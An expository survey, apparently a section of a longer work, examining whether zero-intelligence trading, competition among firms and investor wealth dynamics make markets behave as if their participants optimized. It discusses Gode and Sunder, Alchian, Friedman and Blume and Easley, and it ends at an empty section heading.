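A buyer who never bids above value never proposes a trade that would make them worse off. Game theorists call this property of the trader individual rationality.

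The difference between a budget and the no-loss rule is clearer when a buyer wants several units. If the first unit is worth $100 to the buyer and the second $60, a budget equal to their combined value would be $160, and the buyer could bid $130 for the first unit without exceeding it. The no-loss rule would forbid that bid because it applies to each unit separately, which no budget does. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, adds a laboratory example. In 1987 Kagel, Harstad and Levin ran auctions in which people could bid above value, and expected some of them to do so. They gave every participant a starting balance and excluded anyone who used it up. That is a real budget constraint, and it allows a trader to make losses for some time.

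In a more recent and more modest account, Sunder concedes that traders must "have the judgment to avoid losses". But he describes this condition as "certainly far short of maximization", and as so weak that it is almost indistinguishable from the limits that markets impose anyway. That is true for some traders. A dealer with no capital, who buys only to fill an order at $100, can't pay $120 and settle the account. But a household with savings can pay more for a good than it is worth to them and still settle, so the market's limits don't prevent the loss.

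Gjerstad and Shachat seem to be right about where the no-loss rule belongs. A useful test is whether an auctioneer who doesn't know the traders' values could enforce it. That auctioneer can give priority to the highest bid, hold bidders to their offers and cancel old offers. Similarly, a shopkeeper can enforce the spending limit on Becker's random consumers. But nobody can enforce the no-loss rule from outside without knowing what each unit is worth to each trader. Gode and Sunder could enforce it only because they had assigned those values.

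But individual rationality is not sufficient for an efficient result, although Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that it is both necessary and sufficient. Tubaro describes a market in which buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers' costs are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The largest possible gain is 15, from selling the three lowest-cost units to the buyers with the three highest values. If instead 10 trades with 9, 8 with 7, and so on, nobody makes a loss, but the five trades gain only 5 in total. Efficiency is then 33 percent, and it stays there without resale. An efficient result also requires something that makes good pairings more likely than bad ones. In Gode and Sunder's market, informative bids and an auction that favors the best offers did this together.

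### Does a trader who refuses losses optimize?

Whether random no-loss traders "optimize nothing" depends on what counts as optimizing. Tubaro argues that they improve their position without maximizing it. A buyer who values a good at $100 and pays $99 gains $1 and satisfies the no-loss rule, but a maximizer would try to find out whether somebody is selling for $60. In support, Tubaro cites the nineteenth-century engineer Jules Dupuit, whose consumers never pay more than a thing is worth to them but do not otherwise try to get the best deal. She also criticizes Gjerstad and Shachat for deriving traders' values from utility maximization, because that assumes the kind of rationality in question.

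Tubaro sees further rationality in the rule that traders with several units must trade them in a fixed order, starting with the buyer's most valuable unit. In Dupuit's example, a household values its first two hectoliters of water at 50 francs each, for personal needs, and the last 80 at 1 franc each, to run a fountain. Only someone with consistent priorities would buy the water for personal needs first. Gode and Sunder's programs didn't need such priorities, because the experiment's rules fixed the order. The rule probably wasn't essential, as Gode and Sunder got similar results when each trader had only one unit.

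The random no-loss trader is not a coherent maximizer of money, because it may bid $20 for a unit in one round and $90 in the next when nothing else has changed. Its bids would all be best choices under a utility function that rates all losses as bad and all other outcomes as equally good. But that function is only the no-loss rule in another form, and it gives no reason to expect the trader to look for a better price or plan for one.

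However, it is an overstatement to say that the constrained trader optimizes nothing. It separates acceptable trades from unacceptable ones, which requires access to the unit's value. The auction depends on this information to distinguish between buyers. The unconstrained programs do optimize nothing, and their markets were much less efficient. Gode and Sunder showed that a market can be almost perfectly efficient when its traders avoid losses but do nothing else to benefit themselves. This result is still surprising, though it is weaker than the name "zero intelligence" suggests.

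### When traders get only one chance

Refusing losses is also no longer enough to ensure an efficient result if the auction's rules change slightly. LiCalzi and Pellizzari (2008), in *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, found this when they removed the rule that cancels all open offers after each trade and lets traders draw new ones. With or without the rule, the double auction still did better than the other sequential trading systems they tried.

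The later simulations by LiCalzi and colleagues, in which efficiency fell by almost half without this rule, also separate the loss into two parts. Without new draws, 49.5 percent of the possible gains were lost to missed trades and less than 1 percent to trades by the wrong people. With new draws, the loss from missed trades was only 5.5 percent, but the loss from trades by the wrong people rose to 3.5 percent, because canceling the old offers also removes some good ones that would have kept the wrong people out. Efficiency without new draws hardly depends on the size of the market and was still only 51.7 percent with 1,000 traders.

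LiCalzi and Pellizzari also found that giving the programs some ability to learn sharply raised efficiency in markets without new draws but slightly lowered it in markets with them. Either new draws or learning can thus make a market more efficient, but learning has little to add where new draws are already allowed.

### What adaptive traders add

Which outcomes random traders can produce depends largely on how much information those outcomes require. Traders need to know only their own values and costs for units to reach the buyers who value them most. But for everyone to trade at about the same price, each trader needs some idea of what the others will accept, and can learn this only from earlier bids and trades. Random traders ignore this evidence. A ZIP trader makes only a little use of it, by adjusting a single number as the market runs, but this brings prices much closer to those at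 which people trade.

A market can respond to change without memory. Random traders draw their offers from their current values and costs, so their average price changes as soon as these do. People took longer in the recycled markets because they had to unlearn what they had learned under the old conditions. After the change in session 3, their first 100 prices averaged 184 and the next 38 averaged 197, against a new equilibrium of 205 to 210. But their prices did end up close together, while the random traders' prices remained as widely scattered as before. Flint defines optimization as returning to a small set of states after a disturbance, and in that sense only the human market optimized its price.

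Traders who are better at making money do not necessarily make the market work better. In 1990 the economist Todd Kaplan won a trading tournament at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico, with a program that waited while the others negotiated. It took the deal when a bid and an ask had come close together or time was running out. Such a strategy only works if other traders negotiate. Hanifan and colleagues note that it can be very profitable but does nothing to help the market find a price, and that efficiency falls when too many traders adopt it.

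## Does competition weed out firms that do not maximize profit?

Unlike Gode and Sunder's random traders, who stayed in the market however little they earned, real firms that keep losing money eventually close. Many economists have argued that the surviving firms therefore look as though they had maximized profit, whatever their managers were trying to do.

The argument grew out of a 1940s dispute over the textbook assumption that a firm expands output until one more unit would cost more than it brings in. Richard Lester objected that businessmen do not think this way, and Fritz Machlup replied that they do. According to *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008), Alchian considered both positions irrelevant, because whether a firm survives in the market does not depend on how its managers think.

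### Positive profit is enough

Alchian begins by arguing that "maximize profit" cannot guide a manager's choice under uncertainty. Suppose one project will either earn $300 or lose $100, with equal chances, and another will earn between $60 and $80. The first has the higher average, but nobody can know in advance which will earn more. A manager could still maximize average profit, as later models assume, but Alchian objects that the average ignores the risk.

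A firm can survive without maximizing profit, as long as it doesn't keep making losses. Suppose three firms make the same product at costs of $9, $11 and $14 a unit, and the price is $12. The first two survive. The $9 firm is the most successful in the industry, even if an untried method would cut the cost to $6. Alchian compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf.

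An industry can be predictable even if its firms choose at random. Suppose wages rise, and every laundry owner tells a researcher that they won't change how many people they employ. Laundries that use many workers per machine now have higher costs than those that use few, so they are more likely to close. The average number of workers per machine falls, as textbook theory predicts, although no laundry has changed its staffing. Alchian's prediction is about the population of firms, so asking individual managers how they make decisions can't refute it.

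We also can't easily tell skill from luck by looking at the survivors. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss has drawn level. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, around ten pairs would remain after a thousand years. A company's survival for a hundred years is therefore weak evidence of good management unless we know how many similar companies started out and what risks they took.

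Alchian believed that real firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup, rather than acting at random. Sometimes they copy it imperfectly and end up with something better. In his comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection.

### From survival to "as if" maximization

Stephen Enke, who had urged Alchian to write up the argument, drew a stronger conclusion in 1951. He claimed that in the long run, active competition will leave only firms that have "almost or completely" optimized, through luck or skill (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Economists could then make predictions as if every firm knew how to maximize its profit.

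Enke adds the condition that competition is intense enough to remove any slack. In the example with three firms, the $11 firm is safe while the price is $12. But if the $9 firm expands, or others copy it, the price will fall toward $9 and the $11 firm will start to lose money. A firm then has to do as well as possible just to survive. Alchian had anticipated this argument and rejected it. He wrote that saying survival and maximization coincide under perfect competition hides an important difference behind "a very implausible assumption".

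Milton Friedman made the best-known version of the argument in 1953, and extended it to how firms grow. He argued that a business that behaves like a well-informed profit maximizer, whether by habit or by chance, will prosper and gain the resources to expand. Other businesses will shrink unless somebody keeps putting money in. Friedman concluded that economists could accept profit maximization as a good summary of the conditions for survival.

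The economist Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximization, "we should postulate that basis itself". He meant that economists should model the selection process and see what it produces. This matters because selection might produce maximizers only in some circumstances, and a model that assumes maximization from the start can't show which ones.

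### An industry of firms that never think

Luo (1995), in *Evolution and Market Competition*, built a model that supports Enke's argument. All firms make the same product and have the same costs. They enter the industry without considering whether it is profitable. Each firm picks its output at random on entry and never changes it, and it leaves only when its wealth falls below zero.

Suppose a firm's average cost is lowest, at $10, when it makes 5 units. Firms that make 4 or 6 units have an average cost of $11, and firms that make 3 or 7 have an average cost of $14. At a price of $15, all of them make money and stay. But new firms keep arriving, total output grows, and the price falls. Below $14, the firms that make 3 or 7 units lose money every period until their wealth runs out. Below $11, the same happens to those that make 4 or 6. In the end the price is close to $10 and nearly every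 firm makes 5 units, which is the textbook outcome for an industry of perfectly informed maximizers.

Luo proved that the industry gets arbitrarily close to this outcome, with probability arbitrarily close to one, if firms are small enough relative to the market, entry costs are low enough and enough time passes. Each condition matters. For example, if entry costs the equivalent of $2 a unit, even a newcomer with the best output will fail at once when the price is below $12, so newcomers can't push the price much lower and firms with costs of $11 can survive. And if each firm supplied a fifth of the market, a single exit could raise the price enough to keep the remaining inefficient firms in business.

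Selection here depends on the structure of the market, which makes the price fall as output rises. The lower price then eliminates firms. The industry should also recover from a disturbance, which is the second of the four senses of optimizing. If a new machine made 8 units the cheapest output, firms that make 8 would eventually enter at random and displace the others.

However, maximizing profit is not always enough to survive. In *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009), firms make similar but not identical products and differ in their costs and customers. Some firms that happen to choose their most profitable output still fail. The survivors also have the best technology and the most favorable demand.

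### Growth from retained earnings

Luo's firms never grow, but growth was central to Friedman's argument. Sidney Winter, first alone and later with Richard Nelson, modeled firms that grow by reinvesting their profits. In these models, the firms that earn the highest return grow fastest and eventually dominate.

This kind of selection can be slow. Suppose two firms start with equal capital and reinvest everything, and one earns 10 percent a year and the other 8 percent. The more profitable firm has about 71 percent of their combined capital after 50 years and 86 percent after 100 years. It takes about 250 years to reach 99 percent. The less profitable firm never makes a loss, so it has survived by Alchian's criterion.

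Blume and Easley point out that Nelson and Winter reached their result by holding prices fixed and giving all firms the same technology. Under these assumptions, the best way to run a firm is the same every year. Nelson and Winter themselves warned that the ranking of firms by profitability could otherwise change with market conditions.

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley 2002) proves that growth also depends on the owner's patience, because a patient owner takes less out of the firm. Suppose one firm gets back $1.10 for every dollar it invests and its owner reinvests 95 percent of that, so the firm grows by 4.5 percent a year. Another gets back only $1.08, but its owner reinvests 98 percent, so it grows by about 5.8 percent. The less profitable firm will eventually have almost all the capital. A profit maximizer is therefore sure to drive out a firm with consistently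 lower returns only if its owner is at least as patient as the other firm's.

### Maximizers that are certain to fail

The conflict between profit and survival is sharper when earnings are uncertain. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models a firm whose capital rises and falls with its random earnings. The owner decides how much to withdraw, and the firm fails if the capital runs out. Maximizing profit in this model means maximizing the expected total of withdrawals, with later ones counting for less.

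Capital left in the firm protects it against a run of losses, but the owner could take that money now instead. Each extra dollar adds less protection than the one before. Beyond a certain level, a dollar is worth more to the owner paid out than left in the firm, so a maximizer pays out everything above that level, and the firm's capital never rises beyond it, however well the firm does.

Because of this limit, the firm will eventually fail. Suppose that even with a full reserve, it has a 5 percent chance of failing in any decade. Its chance of lasting a century is then at most about 60 percent, and its chance of lasting a thousand years is below 1 percent. Dutta and Radner prove that a firm run this way will fail in finite time with probability one, and that its expected lifetime is finite.

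A more cautious firm can survive forever. If it has average earnings of m a year, with variance s, starts with capital y and pays out a fixed amount w a year that is less than m, then

probability of never failing = 1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s).

For example, a firm might have $100,000 in capital and average earnings of $10,000 a year, with a standard deviation of $20,000. In thousands of dollars, m is 10, y is 100 and s is 20², or 400. If the owner withdraws $5,000 a year, the firm has a 92 percent chance of never failing. The chance is 39 percent if the owner withdraws $9,000, and zero at $10,000 or more. The cautious firm's capital tends to grow, so its risk of failure falls over time, while the maximizer's reserve stays below the same ceiling.

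Dutta and Radner show that investors will deny financing to non-maximizers only if the most productive firms can generate no more than investors demand. Suppose investors demand payouts with a present value of $1.20 for each dollar they put in, and a very productive firm could generate $1.50. Its owner can satisfy the investors and still use some of the difference to build up a larger reserve. This surplus disappears if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, but even a short delay in copying preserves some of it. If new firms keep arriving and some of them are cautious in this way, the cautious survivors accumulate while the maximizers eventually fail, so the maximizers' share of all firms falls toward zero.

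The theorem is about the number of firms over an unlimited period, so it can't be used to work out what share of firms are maximizers after 50 years, or what share of the economy's money they manage. A firm that fails may have served its investors better than one that survives, because it paid them more while it lasted. Real firms can also raise new money after losses. Dutta and Radner argue that if each rescue costs more than the last, this only postpones the result, but they accept that the threat of a takeover could stop managers from hoarding too much capital. The result does refute Friedman's inference as a general rule, because long-lived firms may be those that valued survival over profit.

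### When prices change with the mix of firms

Even if selection leaves only profit maximizers, the economy may be inefficient. Blume and Easley show this in a model where firms grow only from retained earnings, production takes one period, and all owners are equally patient. A maximizer drives out a firm that has the same technology but consistently does worse. But which technologies survive depends on prices, and prices depend on which firms have grown.

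In one of their examples, four firms use the same input to make two goods, which we can call nuts and bolts. Firm 1 makes mostly nuts and firm 2 mostly bolts, while firms 3 and 4 make both less efficiently. Firm 3 turns ten units of input into 9 nuts and 1.5 bolts. If nine of those units went to firm 1 and one to firm 2, they would produce 9.05 nuts and 1.9 bolts, which is more of both. Another combination of firms 1 and 2 beats firm 4, so an efficient economy would use only the first two firms.

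Nuts are of little use without bolts, so a small surplus of either makes its price collapse. When nuts are scarce, firm 1, which makes them, earns a large profit and reinvests it. The next year there are too many nuts, the price falls, and firm 1 makes a large loss. If people want the two goods in nearly fixed proportions, these swings persist.

The table combines the outputs from Blume and Easley's example with two sets of illustrative prices. A unit of input always costs $1. With steady prices, both goods sell for $1. With swinging prices, nuts sell for $2 and bolts for $0.20 in the first year, and the two prices switch in the second. Firms reinvest all their revenue.

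| Firm | Output from one unit of input | $1 after two years, steady prices | $1 after two years, swinging prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 nut, 0.1 bolts | $1.21 | $0.81 |
| 2 | 0.05 nuts, 1 bolt | $1.10 | $0.60 |
| 3 | 0.9 nuts, 0.15 bolts | $1.10 | $0.88 |
| 4 | 0.3 nuts, 0.7 bolts | $1.00 | $1.08 |

Firm 4 is the worst investment when prices are steady but the best when they swing. Firm 1 doubles its money in the first year, but then loses 60 percent of it. Firm 4 sells enough of both goods to avoid such a heavy loss. In Blume and Easley's simulations, when the goods are hard enough to substitute for each other, only the two inefficient firms remain in the long run. A newcomer with firm 1's better technology loses its money even if it starts with a third of all the capital.

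If firms 1 and 2 merged, they would win. With the fluctuating prices in the table, a merged firm that split its input equally between the two methods each year would turn $1 into about $1.40, far more than firm 4. As separate firms, they can't move money to each other when it would be worthwhile. The efficient combination therefore loses, because selection acts on individual firms.

A capital market could have the same effect as a merger, because investors who foresaw a glut of nuts would invest in bolts instead. But if all investors have correct expectations, they will never finance inefficient firms, so there will be none for selection to eliminate. If some investors are wrong, whether the firms they back survive depends on whether those investors keep their money, which is a separate problem of selection among investors.

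The example shows that selection can favor the wrong firms, but not that it often does. The example requires that the goods be very poor substitutes and that firms be unable to borrow. When people are more willing to substitute one good for the other, the same model converges to the efficient outcome. Blume and Easley's result supports Koopmans, because an economist who assumed profit maximization would predict efficiency in both cases.

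### How strong selection is among real firms

Productivity differs widely among firms in the same industry, whereas it should be about equal if competition quickly removed inefficient firms. In a 2011 survey of the evidence, Chad Syverson reports that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Fontanelli (2023), in *Theories of market selection*, describes such gaps as exceptionally persistent and finds no evidence that firms converge on a single best type.

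Other studies divide an industry's productivity growth into the part that comes from firms improving and the part that comes from productive firms expanding or entering while unproductive ones shrink or close. Fontanelli's survey reports that improvement within firms explains most of the growth and that selection has only a residual role. This is fairly direct evidence against strong selection, but it does not show that competition is unimportant. A firm that copies a successful rival for fear of bankruptcy counts as improving in these calculations, although Alchian would have included imitation in his account.

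International trade shows a similar pattern. Fontanelli notes that some unproductive firms export while some productive ones do not. If selection sorted firms strictly by productivity, only the more productive ones would export.

Part of the explanation may be that markets select for profit, and productivity is only one source of it. Suppose one bakery makes a loaf for $2 before rent and sells it for $2.50 on a side street. Another makes the same loaf for $2.40 before rent and sells it for $3.20 next to a station. If rent rises to $0.60 a loaf for both, the more efficient bakery will close and the other will stay open.

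Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson tested this in 2008 with American producers of nearly uniform goods, such as concrete and ice. Most studies measure productivity by revenue, which makes a firm that can charge high prices look efficient. They had separate data on prices and quantities, so they could distinguish efficiency from high prices. Physically efficient producers tended to charge lower prices. Both efficiency and strong demand helped a producer survive, but demand mattered more. Competition can therefore weed out firms and still leave large gaps in efficiency, and a firm's survival is a poor guide to how efficiently it produces.

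### Three conditions

Selection imitates optimization only if three conditions hold. The first is that the best variant exists. Alchian distinguished the probability that a type of firm appears from the probability that it survives once it has appeared, and warned that either can be high when the other is low. In Luo's model, the best type is sure to appear eventually because a firm has only one number to get right and random entry never stops. If a firm instead had to get 30 independent yes-or-no decisions right, there would be more than a billion combinations, and random entry would be very unlikely to produce the best one in any realistic time.

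Firms can shorten the search through imitation or trial and error, but they may also end it too early. Alchian describes a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can reach the top of its own rock by always going up, but to reach the top of the mound it might first have to go down. A firm can get stuck in the same way if it adopts only changes that immediately raise its profit, and so can an industry if every firm copies the current leader.

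The second condition is that fitness, meaning whatever makes a firm survive or grow, matches the measure we care about. In the models and data above, fitness depended on patience, caution or a good location as well as on profit or productivity. The mismatch can be even larger if we care about the benefit to society as a whole. A factory that saves money by dumping its waste in a river becomes fitter, and stronger competition would help it displace cleaner factories.

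The third condition is that the ranking of variants stays the same for long enough. Of the two firms that earn 10 and 8 percent, the more profitable one has only 59 percent of their combined capital after 20 years. If a change in technology then reverses their returns, the other firm will catch up after another 20 years, and neither will dominate. Faster selection might not help, because it might eliminate the firms that the next change would favor. In Alchian's example, when the gasoline moved to a new road, traffic could resume on that road only because some stranded travelers were still waiting there.

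## Theorems on which investors survive in a market

An inefficient firm can stay in business as long as somebody finances it, so it matters whether investors with bad judgment keep their money. In 1964 the economist Paul Cootner argued that they do not, because investors who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth. Their forecasts would then carry more weight in the market, and prices would move closer to true values. Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who began working on such arguments in 1981, coined the name "market selection hypothesis" for this idea. They and others have since proved theorems that support Cootner under some conditions and contradict him under others.

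### A market that learns although its investors do not

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) starts with a market in which every period ends in state A or state B, and the chance of A is the same each time. One security pays $1 if A occurs, and another pays $1 if B occurs. Every investor saves the same fixed share of their wealth, consumes the rest, and divides the savings between the two securities according to a fixed belief about the chance of A.

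Suppose two investors have each saved $100. The first believes that the chance of A is 0.6 and puts $60 on A and $40 on B. The second believes it is 0.5 and puts $50 on each. The market pays out the whole $200 in either state, so there are 200 securities of each kind. Together the investors spend $110 on A, which makes its price $0.55. In general,

price of A = Σ rᵢ × bᵢ

where rᵢ is investor i's share of all wealth and bᵢ is that investor's belief. The price is the average belief, weighted by wealth.

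At $0.55 each, the first investor's $60 buys about 109 of the A securities. If A occurs, this investor has $109 of the $200, or 54.5 percent. After A, each investor's share changes as follows:

new share = old share × bᵢ / price of A

This is also Bayes's rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. A statistician who thinks the chance of A is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.5 predicts A with probability 0.55 in the first period. Once A has occurred, the probability of the 0.6 hypothesis rises to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.55, or 54.5 percent. The two calculations agree in every later period too. An investor's share of wealth corresponds to a hypothesis's probability, and the price corresponds to the prediction.

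Blume and Easley conclude that "the market is a Bayesian learner", although neither investor ever changes their mind. The investors don't even need beliefs, because the formulas use only the share each one saves and how they divide it. Programs with fixed proportions would produce the same prices. The economist Norman connects this kind of market to biology. If investors have logarithmic utility and the process is Markovian (what happens next depends only on the current state), their shares of consumption follow the replicator dynamics, the equations evolutionary game theorists use to model types that spread when they do better than average.

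The market's structure turns bets into a price, and selection changes whose bets affect that price most. The market also optimizes in Flint's sense. If someone took most of the accurate investor's wealth and gave it to the rival, the price would become less accurate, but it would recover as long as the accurate investor had something left to bet.

### The survival index

To find out who wins in the long run, we need to know how fast wealth moves from one investor to another. Suppose the true chance of A is 0.6, so the first investor is right. Each A multiplies this investor's wealth relative to the rival's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each B multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the average change per period is

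0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020.

This number is the Kullback-Leibler distance of the rival's belief from the truth. With more than two states, it is the sum of p × ln(p/b) over all states, where p is a state's true probability and b is the probability the rival gives it. The distance is zero for a correct belief and positive for any other. The rival's relative wealth falls a thousandfold when its logarithm falls by 6.9, which takes about 6.9/0.020, or 343 periods.

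| Belief about A (truth: 0.6) | Distance per period | Periods until relative wealth falls a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.005 | 1,356 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 343 |
| 0.7 | 0.023 | 306 |
| 0.9 | 0.311 | 22 |

Small errors therefore cause a very slow decline. Halving the error from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the decline take four times as long. Luck also matters for some time. After 100 periods, the investor who believes 0.5 still has an 18 percent chance of being ahead of the one who is right, and after 343 periods the chance is about 3 percent.

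Accuracy is only half of what determines survival. The other half is patience, which economists measure by the discount factor, the weight an investor gives to next period's utility relative to this period's. In the two-state market, investors with logarithmic utility save a share of their wealth equal to their discount factor. Blume and Easley combine the two in the survival index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − distance of beliefs from the truth

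An investor whose index is below the highest in the market will vanish, meaning that their consumption falls to zero in the long run.

Now let the accurate investor have a discount factor of 0.95 and the rival one of 0.98. The accurate investor's index is ln(0.95) − 0, or about −0.051, and the rival's is ln(0.98) − 0.020, or about −0.040. Because the rival's index is higher, the rival ends up with practically everything, and the price of A converges to the wrong value, 0.5. The same would happen with any discount factor for the rival above about 0.969. The rival saves enough to make up for a less accurate belief, just as patient owners can save enough to make up for their firms' lower profits. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, point out that prices in such cases fail to converge even to the most accurate belief held in the market.

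Investors favored by a change in the world, like firms, may take a long time to catch up. If both investors are equally patient and the true chance of A changes to 0.5 after 343 periods, the rival needs about 340 more periods to catch up, and until then the price stays closer to 0.6 than to 0.5. The statistician would also adjust slowly, because both hypotheses assume that the chance of A never changes.

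### What the theorems assume

The two-state market is a special case, since its investors follow simple rules that suit logarithmic utility. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, considers investors who choose how much to save. If they all have the same discount factor, those who predict accurately become the most prosperous and drive out the others, and prices converge to what they would be if everyone's beliefs were correct. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove that in any Pareto optimal allocation of such an economy, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives.

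These results depend on three main conditions. Markets must be complete, meaning that investors can bet on every possible event. The economy's total income must stay between two fixed positive limits. And each investor must maximize the expected sum of discounted utilities over all periods, with a utility function for which the value of an extra dollar of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

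The proof shows why attitudes to risk drop out. Let MU be an investor's marginal utility, the value to them of one more dollar of consumption, and let L be the probability that the investor gave in advance to everything that has happened so far. In an efficient allocation,

MU₂ / MU₁ = k × (β₁/β₂)ᵗ × (L₁/L₂)

where β is a discount factor, t is the number of periods, and k is a constant that depends on initial wealth. If investor 1 has the higher survival index, the right-hand side grows without limit. Investor 1's marginal utility can't fall to zero, because total income is limited, so investor 2's must grow without limit. That can only happen if investor 2's consumption approaches zero. The shape of the utility function affects how fast this happens, but not whether it does.

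An investor who is sure that A will occur half the time in the long run thinks a future in which it occurs 60 percent of the time is impossible, and so is glad to sell all their income in that future for more income in others. If that future arrives, they have nothing left, even though nobody cheated them and they maximized expected utility at every step, given their beliefs.

The theorems are weaker evidence that competition creates coherent maximizers than they may appear, because all the investors in them already maximize expected utility. Markets select only among their beliefs and degrees of patience. Coherence doesn't ensure that an investor survives, since the investor who believes 0.5 is as coherent as the one who believes 0.6. It also does little to constrain what an investor will predict. Blume and Easley prove that any rule for making forecasts from past events, however odd, is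 consistent with Bayesian updating from some initial beliefs, so an outsider who didn't know an investor's initial beliefs could never show that the investor had broken Bayes's rule.

The market does favor some ways of learning over others. Among equally patient Bayesians who all consider the truth possible, those with more parameters to estimate learn more slowly and eventually vanish. The penalty is small. With logarithmic utility, each additional parameter divides an investor's relative wealth by roughly the square root of the number of periods, or about 100 after 10,000 periods. An investor who considers irrelevant possibilities therefore loses to one who happened to rule them out from the start.

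### Selection among arbitrary rules

A 1992 paper by Blume and Easley puts the idea that markets produce rationality to a stronger test, because its investors needn't be rational at all. They follow arbitrary rules for how much to save and how to divide their savings, and the market selects the rule under which an investor's share of wealth has the highest expected growth rate. Blume and Easley show that if one investor saves at least as large a share as anybody else and bets in proportion to the true probabilities, that investor eventually owns everything.

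This way of betting is called the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who described it for gamblers in 1956. Suppose a bet on A or B doubles the money placed on the right outcome, and the chance of A is again 0.6. Putting everything on A gives the highest expected return, 20 percent a period, but the gambler loses everything the first time B occurs and has a 0.6 percent chance of lasting ten periods. The Kelly rule puts 60 percent on A and 40 percent on B. Wealth then rises by 20 percent after an A and falls by 20 percent after a B. In the long run it grows by about 2 percent a period, the highest rate any fixed division can achieve.

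An investor with correct beliefs and logarithmic utility would choose the Kelly rule. So selection among rules can favor behavior that fits a single expected utility function, the third of the four senses of optimizing. That function comes from the arithmetic of reinvestment, in which gains and losses multiply, rather than from anyone's preferences. An investor who cares about something else gains no selective advantage from pursuing it well.

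Rational investors can lose to investors who are not rational. Suppose an investor has correct beliefs but is more cautious than the Kelly rule requires. Economists measure caution by relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If this investor's relative risk aversion is 2, the best division at these odds is about 55 percent on A and 45 percent on B. Suppose a second investor saves the same share and always puts 58 percent on A out of habit. The second investor's wealth will outgrow the first's, because it grows more slowly than the Kelly bettor's by only about 0.001 a period, while the expected utility maximizer's grows more slowly by about 0.005.

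This is consistent with the theorem that attitudes to risk do not affect survival, because the two results treat savings differently. In 1992 Blume and Easley compared rules with the same savings rate, whereas in the later theorems investors choose their savings to suit their preferences. With standard preferences, that choice exactly offsets the effect of caution on the portfolio. Selection among rules lacks this correction unless the rules include it.

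Later work extended the search for a winning rule to markets with more complicated assets. Evstigneev, Hens and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Equilibrium and Evolutionary Dynamics in Asset Markets*, found that under very general assumptions there is a strategy that keeps an investor's share of wealth above a positive minimum forever, whatever strategies other investors use. The strategy is easy to compute, and any other strategy that does this must come to resemble it.

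But selection may be a poor way to find the best rule. LeBaron found that under selection by wealth alone, forecasting parameters settled far from the best ones, and described this as a reminder that wealth selection differs from utility maximization.

### Noise traders

The best-known challenge to market selection came from J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann. They studied noise traders, investors who act on worthless information as if it were useful. In their 1990 paper, noise traders earned higher expected returns than rational investors because they took more risk. In their 1991 paper, overconfident traders who underestimated risk could come to dominate the market. Each would probably do badly, but a lucky few would do so well that the group's share of wealth would rise.

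Blume and Easley reply that a high expected return doesn't ensure survival, as the example of the gambler who puts everything on A shows. They also object that the 1991 model takes prices as given. If noise traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and rational investors could profit from them.

Their third objection concerns the few traders who get lucky. Suppose each trader bets on a separate coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, at odds that double the money on the winning side. Informed traders put 60 percent of their wealth on heads and the rest on tails, while noise traders put 90 percent on heads and the rest on tails. The noise traders' expected wealth grows by 16 percent a period and the informed traders' by only 4 percent. But a typical noise trader loses about a quarter of their wealth each period, because they lose 80 percent of it whenever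 the coin lands tails. After 100 periods, about one noise trader in 400 has more than they started with, and after 300 periods, about one in a million does.

With infinitely many noise traders, there would always be enough lucky ones to keep the group's average growing by 16 percent. With any finite number, there eventually aren't enough lucky ones, and the group's share goes to zero. De Long and colleagues in effect let the number of traders go to infinity before time does. Blume and Easley argue that this is the wrong order, because real economies don't contain infinitely many traders. They are right about the very long run, but a large population of noise traders could stay rich for a long time before then, and the theorem puts no limit on how long.

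### When investors cannot bet on everything

Blume and Easley think a simpler and better argument for noise traders is that informed investors may have no way to bet against them in the market. In one of their examples, two investors buy the same asset, which always doubles their money. One knows this, but the other always expects the asset to triple their money. There is nothing else to trade, so the first investor can't bet that the second is wrong.

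Given their preferences, the accurate investor saves a quarter of their wealth each period, and the optimist, who expects saving to pay better, saves three eighths. Both earn the same actual return, which is lower than the optimist expects every time. Because the optimist saves more, the optimist's wealth relative to the accurate investor's grows by half each period. If they start out equal, the accurate investor has 40 percent of their combined wealth after one period and 2.5 percent after nine.

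In a complete market, the accurate investor could sell the optimist a security that pays only if the money triples. The optimist would pay a lot for it and never collect. Blume and Easley show, in a more complicated version of the example where neither investor is completely certain, that adding such securities reverses the result and the optimist vanishes.

They admit that the example is contrived and that they have no general theorem about which missing securities let which investors survive. But the problem arises in other examples too. Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay found a case in which an investor with correct beliefs and a good deal of patience vanishes from a market with only money and one risky asset. Rieger (2018), in *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, simulated an economy in which households must put up collateral to borrow,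 and those with non-rational expectations survived. Nobody can buy a security for every possible future, so all real markets are incomplete to some extent.

Completeness plays the same role in selection as the possibility of resale did in Gode and Sunder's auctions. In both cases, errors persist if the rules don't allow the trade that would correct them.

### Influence without wealth

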